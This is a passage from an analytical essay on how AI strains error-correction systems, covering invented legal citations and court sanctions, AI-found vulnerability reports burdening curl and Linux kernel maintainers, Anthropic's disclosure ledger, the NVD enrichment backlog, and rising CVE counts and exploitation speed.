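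This last possibility is a real obstacle in the United States. Liu and colleagues' test set contained 132 correct citations that returned nothing from CourtListener, a large free archive of court opinions. Commercial services can charge up to $100 per query. In Canada, a free public database covers nearly all decisions since 2001, and one tribunal there said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search".

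If the case is real, somebody has to read it to see whether it supports the argument. This is a big job for a long brief, and the longest that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000 citations. Newer models also tend to cite more cases per document than older ones, and to cite less famous cases, which take longer to check.

AI systems can do part of this work. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked several systems to find them. GPT-5, with access to search tools, caught 84% of the errors, but about six in ten of its warnings were false. It took an average of 15 steps per excerpt, and the typical excerpt had only two citations. Only about one in four of Claude Opus 4.8's warnings were false, but it missed more than a third of the errors. Newer models have since replaced both.

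AI checkers also often pick an answer when none of the options is right. Demir gave six language models passages from court opinions, each with a list of possible holdings, the rulings for which the passage might be citing a case. When the correct holding was missing from the list and the right answer was "none of these", the models still picked a holding 38% to 86% of the time. Demir then accepted the best model's answer only if it matched that of a second system, which gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. This halved the wrong citations but sent more items to a person.

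Nobody seems to have measured how much it costs to disprove one citation. The fee awards of $39,000 and $55,000 give some idea of what opponents spend, though they cover arguing over sanctions as well as checking citations. Most opponents probably recover much less, since only about a quarter of the American cases involving lawyers include any dollar amount.

Invented citations also take up the court's time. A New York magistrate judge, Lee Dunst, found that five cases cited in a motion didn't exist. Dunst then had to survey the law on lawyers' misuse of AI instead of "resolving a routine matter of civil procedure", according to an article carried by both Bloomberg Government and Stanford CIS. Even a warning takes a judge's time, because somebody first has to establish that the case is fake.

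### Do sanctions deter?

Penalties have gone up. Dunst put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000, and Bloomberg Government reported that courts were now demanding thousands more. Cases multiplied over the same period. In a press report that Slashdot reposted as *'AI Slop' in Court Filings*, Rob Freund, a lawyer who collects these cases, concluded that penalties "are not having a deterrent effect". His evidence was that "it continues to happen". Some judges have reached the same conclusion and raised their penalties in response.

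That inference is weaker than it sounds, because the use of AI grew as well. If the number of AI-assisted filings grows tenfold and courts find five times as many fake citations in them, the rate of caught fakes per filing has halved. We can't tell whether something like this happened, because there is no count of AI-assisted filings.

Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* found signs of AI drafting in almost no complaints from Santa Clara County in 2022 and in more than a third of those examined from 2026. It also found that such estimates can depend heavily on the detector's settings, with one detector flagging anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints.

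*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer in federal civil cases rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT to 16.9% after it, and that their filings went up by 55%. In two categories with some of the largest increases, about 14% of the complaints that weren't on a standard court form looked AI-written. The study can't prove that AI caused the rise, but the figures suggest that AI-assisted filings have multiplied since 2022.

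Scrutiny of citations has also grown. Freund and other volunteers set up alerts for phrases such as "fabricated cases" in new decisions, and judges who have read about Mata have a reason to look up an unfamiliar case. A fake that would have passed unnoticed in 2023 is therefore more likely to end up in the database today.

Sanctions probably deter lawyers more than people who represent themselves. A lawyer has a licence and a reputation to lose, and will have heard of colleagues who got into trouble. Someone suing for the first time may not know that a chatbot can invent a case, let alone that a court fined somebody for citing one. Cohen-Sasson found that complaints that looked AI-written came disproportionately from first-time filers, so punishing one of them does little to influence the next. One exception is a Quebec man who learned from a lawyer that four of the cases he planned to cite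 didn't exist and filed them anyway, according to The Canadian Press' *Quebec man ordered to pay $1,000* (2026).

Liu and colleagues report that the self-represented share of cases has risen every year. Sanctions may be making lawyers more careful, but the share would also rise if more people were going to court without a lawyer. Cases involving lawyers are still increasing. By Vaquill's count, the American total went from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

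Penalties are also unpredictable. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which a lawyer had submitted false citations. The majority only reminded the lawyer to take more care, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions like those the court had imposed in other recent cases. A lawyer weighing the risk has to consider both the chance that anyone checks and the chance that the judge does more than issue a warning.

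Even if the decline in 2026 is real, it won't show that deterrence worked, because better models could also explain it, as Charlotin argues. Liu and colleagues found no steady improvement up to late 2025. In their test, an early ChatGPT model invented about 25% of its legal citations, the best release of 2024 invented 1.2%, and GPT-5.1 invented 6.6%. But people used newer models than these in 2026. Comparing lawyers with everyone else would be one way to separate the two explanations, since better models should help both groups, but only lawyers risk losing a licence.

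I think sanctions have some effect on lawyers and very little on anyone else, but I wouldn't rely much on that view until somebody counts the invented citations in a random sample.

### Invented cases in judgments

The worst outcome is for an invented citation to get past both the opponent and the judge and end up in a decision. This is easier because American trial judges often sign orders drafted by the winning side.

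In 2025, an appeals court in Georgia threw out a trial court's order that had relied on fake cases. The party defending the order had cited more nonexistent cases in the appeal. Judge Watkins sent the matter back, partly because the fakes made it impossible to review the order properly, according to *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*. Watkins also warned that a litigant might defy a genuine ruling by claiming to doubt its authenticity.

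Invented authorities also appeared in a 2026 decision in Payne v. State, another Georgia case. A Quebec court annulled an arbitration award over the same problem. The Supreme Court of India is reviewing an insolvency order that allegedly relied on invented authorities.

In each of these cases, someone challenged the decision. Many losing parties can't afford to, or don't realise that the cases cited against them are fake. Arbitration is even harder to monitor, because awards are often confidential and the grounds for challenging them are narrow.

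A fake citation in a judgment can also spread, because lawyers have good reason to trust what they find in a court's opinion. Even a judge who exposes a fake usually has to name it. The two main American research services, Westlaw and Lexis, have begun to mark such decisions. Lexis is introducing a notice that a decision refers to "unverifiable citations that may be invalid", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The wording on both services has changed, and the librarian tracking these cases on Westlaw found out only when an automatic alert stopped working.

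## Open-source maintainers and vulnerabilities found by AI

AI mostly adds errors in journals and courts, but in open-source software it mostly finds errors that people made. Open-source code is public, so anyone can ask an AI model to find vulnerabilities in it, and in 2026 the models became good at this. Every report goes to a maintainer, often a volunteer, who has to check whether it is right.

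### From private report to patch

Someone who finds a vulnerability normally reports it privately, because announcing it would tell attackers where to look. The rest of the process follows CERT/CC's sequence, with the maintainers both checking the report and writing the fix. They release the corrected version with a description of the flaw, usually under a CVE number, which identifies it in the public list of known vulnerabilities.

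By convention, the finder publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if one is released sooner, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The deadline discourages maintainers from leaving a report unaddressed, and the gap after the patch gives users time to update. But a volunteer who receives 18 reports in a day has 18 deadlines in the same week three months later.

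### Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, publishes an unusually detailed account of what happens to flaws found by AI. It has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, largely with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it initially offered only to selected organisations because it feared misuse. The models produce "candidates", or possible flaws. Anthropic passes some of them to one of six outside security firms, which reproduces the flaw, judges its severity and writes a report for the maintainer. It sends others to maintainers without this check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them.

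According to Anthropic (2026), the models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities by 2 November 2026. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. Maintainers of 680 projects had received 5,087 reports, 1,862 through the firms and 3,225 directly. They had replied to 3,635 and patched 629.

Findings were held up at several points. About 28,000 candidates had gone to neither a firm nor a maintainer. Thousands of confirmed findings had not reached maintainers, partly because others had already reported some of the flaws and partly because Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report everything it has confirmed. Maintainers had replied to 71% of the reports they received. The biggest drop came after the reply, at the stage of writing and releasing a fix.

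Anthropic's figures from 22 May show how this changed over five months.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, sent without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Between the two dates, there were about 21 new reports a day and about three new patches. At three patches a day, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the existing reports, even if no more arrived. Some of those reports will never lead to a patch, because they are false positives or describe flaws the maintainer has decided not to fix.

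Patches grew about sixfold while reports grew only threefold, so this doesn't amount to saturation. When reports rise quickly, the patched share is lower because patches lag behind reports. In May, Anthropic gave this lag as one reason for the small number of patches. It also said that it was probably missing some patches that projects had released unannounced, and that maintainers were overloaded. Several had told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down.

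The first reason no longer applies to the oldest reports, because the 90-day window for everything reported by 22 May had closed by late August. Even if all 629 patches had been for those 1,596 reports, about 60% of the reports would still have been unpatched in November. The real share is probably higher because some patches must have been for newer reports, although any duplicates among the 1,596 would lower it.

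Maintainers seem to put serious flaws first. By 22 May they had patched 75 of the 530 flaws that Anthropic classed as high or critical severity, or 14%, compared with about 2% of the rest. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that average can't include flaws that are still unpatched.

Repairs go much faster when the people searching the code also own it. Companies using Claude Security, which Anthropic sells, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, about 100 a day. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. These numbers come from Anthropic's announcement and aren't adjusted for severity, but the difference from three a day across 680 projects is too large for those limitations to explain. A company can assign staff to fix vulnerabilities, but Anthropic can only report them to volunteer maintainers.

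### How far to trust the ledger

In November, three of the totals fell, including the number of flaws reported. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many of the reports duplicated the company's other findings, so it stopped counting them, along with some it had withdrawn. Removing duplicates raises the patched share even if no more flaws are patched. The May figures predate this change, so the improvement from 6% to 12% may be a little smaller than it looks. None of the totals include the time maintainers had already spent on the duplicates.

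Anthropic is also reporting on its own programme, and it profits if people believe its models are exceptionally good at finding flaws. The doubters include the computer security writer Bruce Schneier and the vulnerability research company VulnCheck.

Outsiders can check part of the record. Anthropic publishes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of each finding's details, and when it later releases the details, anyone can confirm that they match. A match proves that Anthropic had written up the finding by the time it published the hash, but not that the flaw was real or important. The published CVE records are better evidence of that. Fewer than 100 of the 230 were public in early November, but they include flaws in widely used programs such as OpenSSL, PostgreSQL and the Linux kernel. One, in the encryption library wolfSSL, would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's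 website. The programme clearly finds serious flaws, but the public records cover only a small part of the thousands it has reported.

The firms behind the 94% confirmation rate count a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. They also choose the most serious-looking candidates first, so the rate may be lower for the rest. A real bug may also be less dangerous than the model's rating suggests. As of May, Mythos Preview had rated 1,752 of the reviewed findings as high or critical, and reviewers agreed with that rating for 62% of them.

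A maintainer can be much harder to convince. In the spring, a third party ran Mythos Preview on curl, a data-transfer program that is part of most phones, cars and games consoles. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that he found it "a little amusing" that the AI had confirmed them by itself. The curl team accepted one. According to SecurityWeek, three of the others were issues that curl's documentation already described, and the fourth was a bug with no security risk. Some of those four could have counted as true positives under Anthropic's definition.

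### curl's year

In 2025, curl's main problem was worthless reports. The project had run a bug bounty since April 2019, paying people who reported genuine vulnerabilities. It was a good deal for curl, which learned of 87 vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000, according to Stenberg. But people were also sending in more and more AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. Stenberg ended the bounty at the end of January 2026, hoping that fewer people would send such reports if they couldn't earn money from them.

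AI tools had already proved useful to curl when the people running them worked with the project. In October 2025, the team finished working through 809 possible problems that two tools, ZeroPath and Aisle, had flagged. About 15% were real, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 17 October. The people running these tools also kept in touch afterwards, unlike someone who pastes a chatbot's answer into a form.

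When the bounty ended, curl also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a commercial platform for vulnerability reports, to GitHub. Stenberg (2026) conceded that the move was a mistake, and the project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that worthless reports had since stopped being a problem. Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, which was already more than double that of earlier years. Between 15% and 16% turned out to be vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI, and a growing share of the others described ordinary bugs. Nearly all the reports showed signs of AI use.

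Ending the bounty probably drove away some time-wasters, but the models were also improving quickly, so it's hard to say which mattered more. In what Stenberg called an unscientific poll, developers from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, Python and git, reported the same improvement curl had seen.

The better reports soon became a burden. On one Thursday in May, a public holiday in Sweden, 18 arrived within 24 hours. Two years earlier, that many would have arrived over two months, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 18 May. The team hurried to assess them because it did not know when the next such day would come. By early June, curl was receiving more than one report a day and had 13 vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, according to his email of 5 June. The release later that month fixed 18 vulnerabilities, more than any before it, and Stenberg found it hard to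 keep track of them all, according to his email of 26 June.

### Why good reports can be harder to handle

A maintainer can close a worthless vulnerability report and ban the sender, but a correct report needs a fix, a test, a severity rating, a public description and often changes to older versions that people still use.

Suppose that rejecting a bad report takes an hour and dealing with a real vulnerability takes ten. A team that gets 20 reports a month, one of them real, spends 29 hours on them. If the number of reports doubles to 40 and the share that are real rises from 5% to 15%, the team has 34 to reject and six to fix, which takes 94 hours, more than three times as long.

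The result depends on how quickly the team can spot a bad report. A long, plausible one can take most of a day to disprove, and if bad reports took as long as good ones, only the total number of reports would matter. A correction system also needs better reports. Readers of curl's code are catching more of its errors and the team is correcting them, so correction coverage has almost certainly gone up, but the same few people have to do the extra work.

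Maintainers also find it hard to ignore reports. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Stenberg described the pressure as "primarily mental". The team could have ignored the reports, he wrote, but felt responsible for the software and was proud of its work. The team was under great strain even though all the vulnerabilities of the previous few years had been of low or medium severity.

### A month without reports

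The curl project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for July 2026, a break Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). The team closed its HackerOne form, ignored reports sent by email, and delayed the next release by two weeks to leave time for the backlog. People could still report ordinary bugs through GitHub, and companies with paid support contracts kept their full service. Stenberg wrote that the team would read about anyone else's emergencies in August.

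The pause put curl at odds with the rules for organisations that issue their own CVE numbers, which require an answer to some critical reports within 72 hours. Stenberg replied that a higher body could issue a number if necessary, and nobody needed one. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he wrote that the pause was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested, reviewed code that had been waiting, and enjoyed the work again. Several other projects took a break too.

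No company bought a support contract to get cover for July. Stenberg took this to mean that commercial users weren't worried, but many of them may never have heard about the pause, since companies whose products contain curl don't necessarily read his blog.

The team had feared a surge of reports when the form reopened on 3 August. The first report came after half an hour, but only seven arrived in the first week, according to Stenberg's email of 8 August, and just one was a new vulnerability, of low severity. That weekly rate was no higher than in early June, so a month's worth of reports clearly hadn't built up. The second week was also quiet, according to his email of 14 August, apart from one worthless AI report, whose sender the team banned.

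Nobody knows what happened to the reports expected in July. Some finders may have lost interest or turned to other projects. Stenberg also belongs to security teams that didn't take a break, and they saw little slowdown. If people with similar tools had been finding the same flaws in curl, a month of searching might also have produced fewer distinct reports than the team expected.

The calm lasted only a few weeks. Stenberg wrote in an email of 5 September that the team had stopped assessing reports for a few days at the end of August to finish a release, and had returned to an "extensive queue", mostly from Aisle. By early October, 22 vulnerabilities were waiting for the release due on the 14th. One was high-severity, the first since 2023, and the team brought the release forward by a few weeks to fix it.

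The June, September and October releases together account for 49 vulnerabilities. In April, Stenberg had predicted close to 50 for the whole year and called that an explosion.

The pause therefore helped the maintainers a lot but did little to reduce the number of flaws. It also risked delaying urgent fixes, though this happened not to matter much. If somebody had reported the high-severity flaw on 1 July, the team wouldn't have looked at the report for a month. That delay is reasonable if the alternative is that maintainers give up, but the same policy would be more dangerous for a program whose flaws are usually serious. Stenberg expects the project to take another break, although he would prefer the workload to fall enough that it doesn't need one.

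### Duplicates on the Linux kernel's security list

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers and all Android phones, has far more developers than curl, but its private security reports go to a small team. Willy Tarreau, a developer who helps to handle them, described how their number had grown in a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced in April. The team received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. That rose to around ten a week during 2025, and Tarreau blamed the increase on worthless AI reports. Since the start of 2026, the team had received between five and ten a day. Most of these were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to deal with them.

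The list had also started to get duplicates every day, which Tarreau said had never happened before. Different people were running similar tools on the same code and finding the same bugs. (Duplicates can also help to estimate how many flaws nobody has found yet.)

In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, wrote that AI reports had made the project's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable". His post appears in GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026). People were spending all their time forwarding reports or explaining that somebody had fixed the bug a week or a month earlier, which Torvalds called "entirely pointless churn". Keeping the list private makes this worse because finders can't see what others have already sent.

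A duplicate report may be accurate, but someone still has to read far enough to recognise it as a duplicate, and that work produces no correction.

### New rules for reporters

The kernel developers responded by dropping secrecy for most AI-found bugs. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* requires anyone who used AI to find a bug to treat it as public, because several researchers keep finding the same bugs at once, often on the same day. If so, attackers with the same tools can find them too, and a private report mainly delays the fix. Public reports also let people check whether a bug is already known.

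That argument is strong for bugs that any popular model can find, but weaker for bugs that require an unreleased model or a skilled researcher, since publishing those could reveal them to attackers who would have missed them. The rules partly allow for this. Under them, a reporter should say publicly that a working demonstration exists, but send it only to maintainers who ask. Anyone unsure whether a bug belongs on the private list should still report it there.

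If the kernel developers are right about how quickly other people find the same bugs, attackers may already know about some of the bugs in Anthropic's 4,458 unpatched reports, however carefully Anthropic and the maintainers keep the details private.

The kernel's rules require reporters to do more of the checking. A report must name the exact version affected and explain the problem briefly in plain text, without speculating about terrible consequences. The reporter should test the demonstration and propose a tested fix, and AI-written fixes also need checking. People who use an AI assistant should have it read the rules first. Maintainers may ignore reports that don't comply, and the rules discourage reports about old code that hardly anyone uses.

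Even when a bug remains private, the kernel developers will hold back a finished fix for at most seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. This limit isn't directly comparable to the 90-day convention, which starts when someone discovers the flaw and allows time to write the fix. But the kernel's rule leaves users much less time between the fix and its publication.

Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* that the kernel developers revised the rules again for Linux 7.4, with instructions for first-time reports, follow-ups and fixes for AI-found bugs. Rudra (2026) confirms in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that AI-found bugs still go through the public process with no embargo. Reporters now have a week to answer maintainers' questions, as Rudra's headline suggests. It is too soon to say whether the changes have reduced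 maintainers' workload.

### More fixes, and more to fix

Linux kernel developers are fixing more flaws. Versions 6.9 to 6.19 each fixed about 500 flaws with CVE numbers, while version 7.0 fixed more than 1,000 and version 7.2 more than 1,500, according to the Russian site linux.org.ru's *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026) ("Number of CVEs fixed in the Linux kernel nears 2,000 per release"). The numbers come from Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions. He joked that some random tools seemed to have become a little better at finding bugs.

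The count covers flaws that developers fixed, not ones they introduced, so a higher count doesn't mean that newer kernels are less safe. It also doesn't show that developers are keeping up. Reports to the private list grew more than tenfold while fixes tripled, but these growth rates can't be compared directly because many reports are duplicates and many fixes never involve the list. Maintainers say they are "completely overwhelmed", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. Netdev's announcement of a talk by Kroah-Hartman says that networking developers had the heaviest load.

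In his slides for *LLMs and the kernel security process* (2026), Kroah-Hartman describes how somebody had AI search 200 programs for flaws. The search took three days, cost $10,000 in computing, and produced 108 verified critical findings, at less than $100 each. The slides don't give a comparable cost for fixing them. He does say that the kernel's security team now has funding for one full-time developer to help with its reports.

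## The US vulnerability database and the installation of patches

A fix protects only the people who install it. A large organisation runs too many programs for its staff to follow every maintainer's announcements, so it uses a scanner, a tool that compares the software on its machines with a database of known flaws. Many scanners get their data from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a free service run by the US standards agency, NIST. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw in the database.

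### From CVE number to installed patch

More than 500 organisations can issue CVE numbers, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026). Most are software vendors or security research groups. The issuer publishes an entry with a short description of the flaw, and the NVD copies it automatically within about an hour.

In the next step, called enrichment, NIST's analysts classify the flaw, collect links to useful sources, score its severity from 0 to 10 and list the affected products and versions in a machine-readable format. The product list takes the longest, according to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). Every product needs a standard name from NIST's dictionary, and an analyst has to create one if it is missing. Some vendors try to supply the list themselves, but even large ones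 get the format wrong, so the analysts have to redo it.

The scanner uses the product list to work out which machines have the flaw. Security staff use the severity score, among other things, to decide what to patch first. If the product list is missing, a scanner that relies on the NVD may report nothing, just as it would if no machine had the flaw.

### How the NVD fell behind

NIST mostly kept up with new entries until February 2024, when its contract for analysts lapsed and enrichment almost stopped. Managers had known since July 2022 that they would need a new contractor. The cybersecurity agency CISA, which had paid about half of the NVD's costs in 2023, also stopped contributing. NIST signed a new contract in May 2024, but didn't have a fully trained team until November.

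NIST had promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General calculated that NIST would have had to process about 6,200 entries a month to do so. NIST has never processed more than 5,000 in a month, and could have processed only about 5,300 even if every analyst had been trained and working on nothing else. The backlog grew from about 13,000 entries in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025.

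The database broke down because of a contract, and the volume of CVEs then made it much harder to recover. NIST's lawyers complained that the evaluation ignored a surge in CVEs that came with the rise of AI, but that surge doesn't explain how the backlog began. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts 2,779 published CVE entries in February 2024, hardly more than the 2,658 in December 2023.

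NIST (2026) reported in April that submissions grew 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still couldn't clear the backlog. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than in the same period of 2025.

NIST has therefore enriched only entries that meet its priority criteria since 15 April. It still lists the others, labelled as lowest priority. It moved the whole backlog from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, and may return to those entries if it has time. It has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score to flaws that already have one, and it re-analyses a changed entry only if it knows that the change matters.

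The relabelling removed tens of thousands of entries from the queue without anyone analysing them, but users at least no longer have to guess whether an entry is about to be processed.

### What the priority rules protect

The rules give priority to flaws that could do widespread damage, including those in software that NIST defines as critical. Flaws that attackers are already using still come first. CISA keeps a catalogue of these, and civilian federal agencies have two weeks to fix each one.

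Under the old system, NIST didn't always analyse even these flaws promptly. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General checked 226 flaws that CISA had added to the catalogue and NIST had not yet analysed. For 34% of them, NIST took longer than one weekday, the inspectors' own standard for timeliness. With fewer low-priority entries to analyse, NIST should find that standard easier to meet.

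Losing NIST's severity scores probably does little harm, because by August 2025 nearly 80% of the organisations issuing CVE numbers supplied scores, and CISA added missing ones. The scores are also less objective than they look. When the inspectors had pairs of their own specialists independently rate 69 flaws, both members of a pair gave the same rating for only eight. NIST replied that its analysts train for months and double-check every score, so they may well be more consistent than the inspectors' specialists.

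The product lists are harder to replace. CISA produced some in 2024 but stopped that December, partly because they took so long to produce, leaving NIST as the only government source. Users of obscure or specialised software are likely to lose most, since their programs seldom count as critical. They can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular entry, but only if they already know about the flaw, which they were relying on the scanner to find.

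In *Two Months In* (Bos, 2026), a company that sells replacement data calls the change "problematic" because security teams depend on NIST's assessments. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the inspectors heard something similar. Of the security professionals they surveyed, 80% thought the NVD provided data they couldn't get elsewhere, though 75% relied on it less than they had before the backlog began. All of them had signed an open letter complaining about the database, so they were not a typical group of users.

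By autumn 2026, organisations were publishing far more CVE entries than NIST had planned for under its new rules. They published about 86,000 between May and November. At its record 2025 pace of about 3,500 a month, NIST would have enriched fewer than 25,000 of them. In October and November, that pace would have covered about one entry in five.

NIST hopes to automate more of the work. In September it held a webinar on using an AI agent for enrichment (NIST, *ITL AI Webinar*). It also asked the public which tasks AI could take over and which should stay under human review, according to TechInformed's *NIST considers automating its vulnerability database*. Responses were due by 13 October. Matching product names seems a promising task for AI, because a person can check the result against the vendor's notice. Severity scoring looks less promising, because the inspectors also tried an AI model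 on their sample and found it about as inconsistent as their specialists.

### More flaws, or more entries?

The number of new CVE entries more than quadrupled between 2025 and late 2026. These averages come from Epoch AI's monthly counts:

| Period | New CVE entries per month | Share rated high or critical |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3,983 | 41% |
| January–March 2026 | 4,872 | 47% |
| April–June 2026 | 6,763 | 49% |
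| July–September 2026 | 12,310 | 55% |
| October–November 2026 | 17,112 | 48% |

The database had 109,348 entries for 2026 by 5 December, compared with 47,801 for the whole of 2025. The share rated serious also rose, so the extra entries are not mainly trivial, although the people who issue CVE numbers usually assign the ratings.

As with the kernel's fixes, a higher count doesn't mean that the software got worse. An entry's date is its publication date, and the count can rise for several reasons unrelated to new mistakes.

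The CVE count can rise because of changes in who reports vulnerabilities and how. The CVE Program announced 23 new issuing organisations in a single newsletter in May. The Linux kernel project began issuing its own CVE numbers in February 2024 and soon assigned them to thousands of bug fixes. The count can also fall for administrative reasons. It was about a quarter lower in November 2025 than a year earlier, partly because one large issuer, Patchstack, was busy with an internal migration, according to Gooding in *November CVEs Fell 25% YoY, Driven by Slowdowns at Major CNAs*.

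The kernel accounts for a small part of the recent growth. Its developers now fix about 1,000 more numbered flaws per version than before version 7.0. With a new version every nine or ten weeks, that adds perhaps 500 entries a month, while the total has grown by about 13,000 a month.

Another possible cause is backfilling, which means issuing CVE numbers for flaws that were already public elsewhere. Jerry Gamblin, who helps produce the annual CVE forecast for FIRST, an association of security teams, published his own *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026). It raised the forecast for the year from 43,757 to 65,632, but warned that the total could be lower if GitHub finished backfilling its advisories or the security company VulnCheck stopped adding so many entries. The official update, *The 2026 Vulnerability Forecast Update* (Gamblin and Leverett, 2026), also pointed to AI-assisted discovery.

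The revised forecast was out of date within months. It allowed for 5,736 entries in September, but there were 14,922. The forecast already included backfilling at the same rate, so either backfilling sped up enormously or something else changed. AI-assisted discovery is the most likely explanation. The timing fits, because capable models reached selected security teams from April onwards, and maintainers saw the same surge in their private reports.

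No one can yet say how many of the entries AI found, because CVE records have no standard place to note it. Anthropic's programme, the best documented, accounts for only about 230 CVE records. If AI is behind most of the growth, most of the finds must come from other people using similar tools.

Some entries in the official CVE list don't describe a separate flaw, and the list also omits many flaws. The commercial database VulnDB tracked 44,146 vulnerabilities in 2025, about 4,000 fewer than the number of CVE entries, according to *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?* (2026). VulnDB also lists more than 116,000 flaws from all years that have no CVE number.

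AI can add entries for flaws that don't exist. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVE entries from one GitHub repository and concluded that AI had invented 54 of them. They had all reached the NVD, and one had the maximum severity score of 10. NIST doesn't have to read an entry before it appears there, and under the new rules it might not read it afterwards either. Unlike a false report to one maintainer, an invented entry wastes the time of every security team that looks into it.

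### How fast organisations patch

For its 2026 report on data breaches, Verizon looked at how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with the software flaws that CISA lists as known to be used by attackers. The organisations fully fixed 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, CyberScoop reported. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

The median of 43 days probably understates how long organisations take to fix flaws. If they fixed only about a quarter of the flaws, a median for all of them couldn't be calculated yet, so the figure presumably leaves out those that were still open.

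Some of the data came from the security company Qualys, which contributed more than a billion anonymised records from four years of these reports, according to *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026). Organisations that pay for a scanner are likely to patch better than those that don't, so patching across all organisations may well be worse than the data suggest.

Organisations may have fixed as many flaws as before, even though the share they fixed fell. The median number of catalogued flaws per organisation had been 11, and CyberScoop reported a jump. At 38%, an organisation with 11 flaws would fix about four. If it then had 16 flaws and fixed the same number, the share would fall to about 26%. Real organisations vary too much for this calculation to be exact, but it shows that saturation, with patching capacity fixed while flaws increase, would be enough to produce the decline.

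### How fast attackers move

A patch also gives attackers information, because they can compare the old code with the new to work out what the flaw was and then attack anyone who hasn't updated. A patch can therefore put users who don't install it in more danger, which a newspaper correction doesn't do to readers who miss it.

Google's security company Mandiant measures the average time between a patch and the first known attack on the flaw. The average was 63 days in 2018–19, 32 in 2021–22 and five in 2023, according to *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026). For 2025 Mandiant estimated it at minus seven days, meaning attacks began on average a week before the patch existed.

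Patching can still be useful when the average is negative. The average covers only flaws that somebody attacked, and a few attacks that began months before a patch can lower it a lot. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that Google's threat researchers saw attacks on only 0.23% of the flaws published in 2026. The real share is somewhat higher because the researchers couldn't observe every attack.

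The number of attacked flaws is nevertheless growing about as fast as the number of CVE entries. The researchers recorded 141 between January and August 2026, or about 18 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about 11 a month. About three of the additional seven a month were zero-days, flaws that attackers used before a patch was available. The other four had a patch that some users hadn't installed. The researchers suspect that AI is helping attackers turn patches and public descriptions into working attacks more quickly.

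CISA's catalogue has grown as well. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions by 27 November, against 224 in 2025.

An AI tool found one of the attacked flaws, in remote-access software made by BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of publication, and five more groups were using it within a week. An organisation that took the median 43 days to patch would have been exposed for more than a month. But the flaw was unusually attractive to attackers because it let outsiders run commands on a machine without a password.

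AI-found flaws tend to be more useful to attackers. Half of those that Google identified would let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google's researchers attribute this largely to research programmes directing AI tools at sensitive systems. Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that VulnCheck found attackers had used 1% of AI-discovered flaws. That is about four times Google's figure for all flaws, although the headline presents it as reassuringly low. The two companies may count attacks differently, so the gap could be smaller than it looks.

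Because so few flaws are ever attacked, patching in the right order matters more than patching everything. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends considering evidence of attacks, how exposed a machine is and what the business would lose, rather than severity alone. About half of this year's entries are rated high or critical, so a security team that went by severity would still have over 50,000 entries to consider first. The team's scanner would rule out most of them, but only if someone had listed the affected products.

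### What CVE counts reveal about AI-written code

AI also writes a growing share of the code that people check for flaws. SSLab, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tries to count the resulting CVEs in its *Vibe Security Radar*. The name comes from "vibe coding", which means telling an AI tool what a program should do and accepting the code with little or no review.

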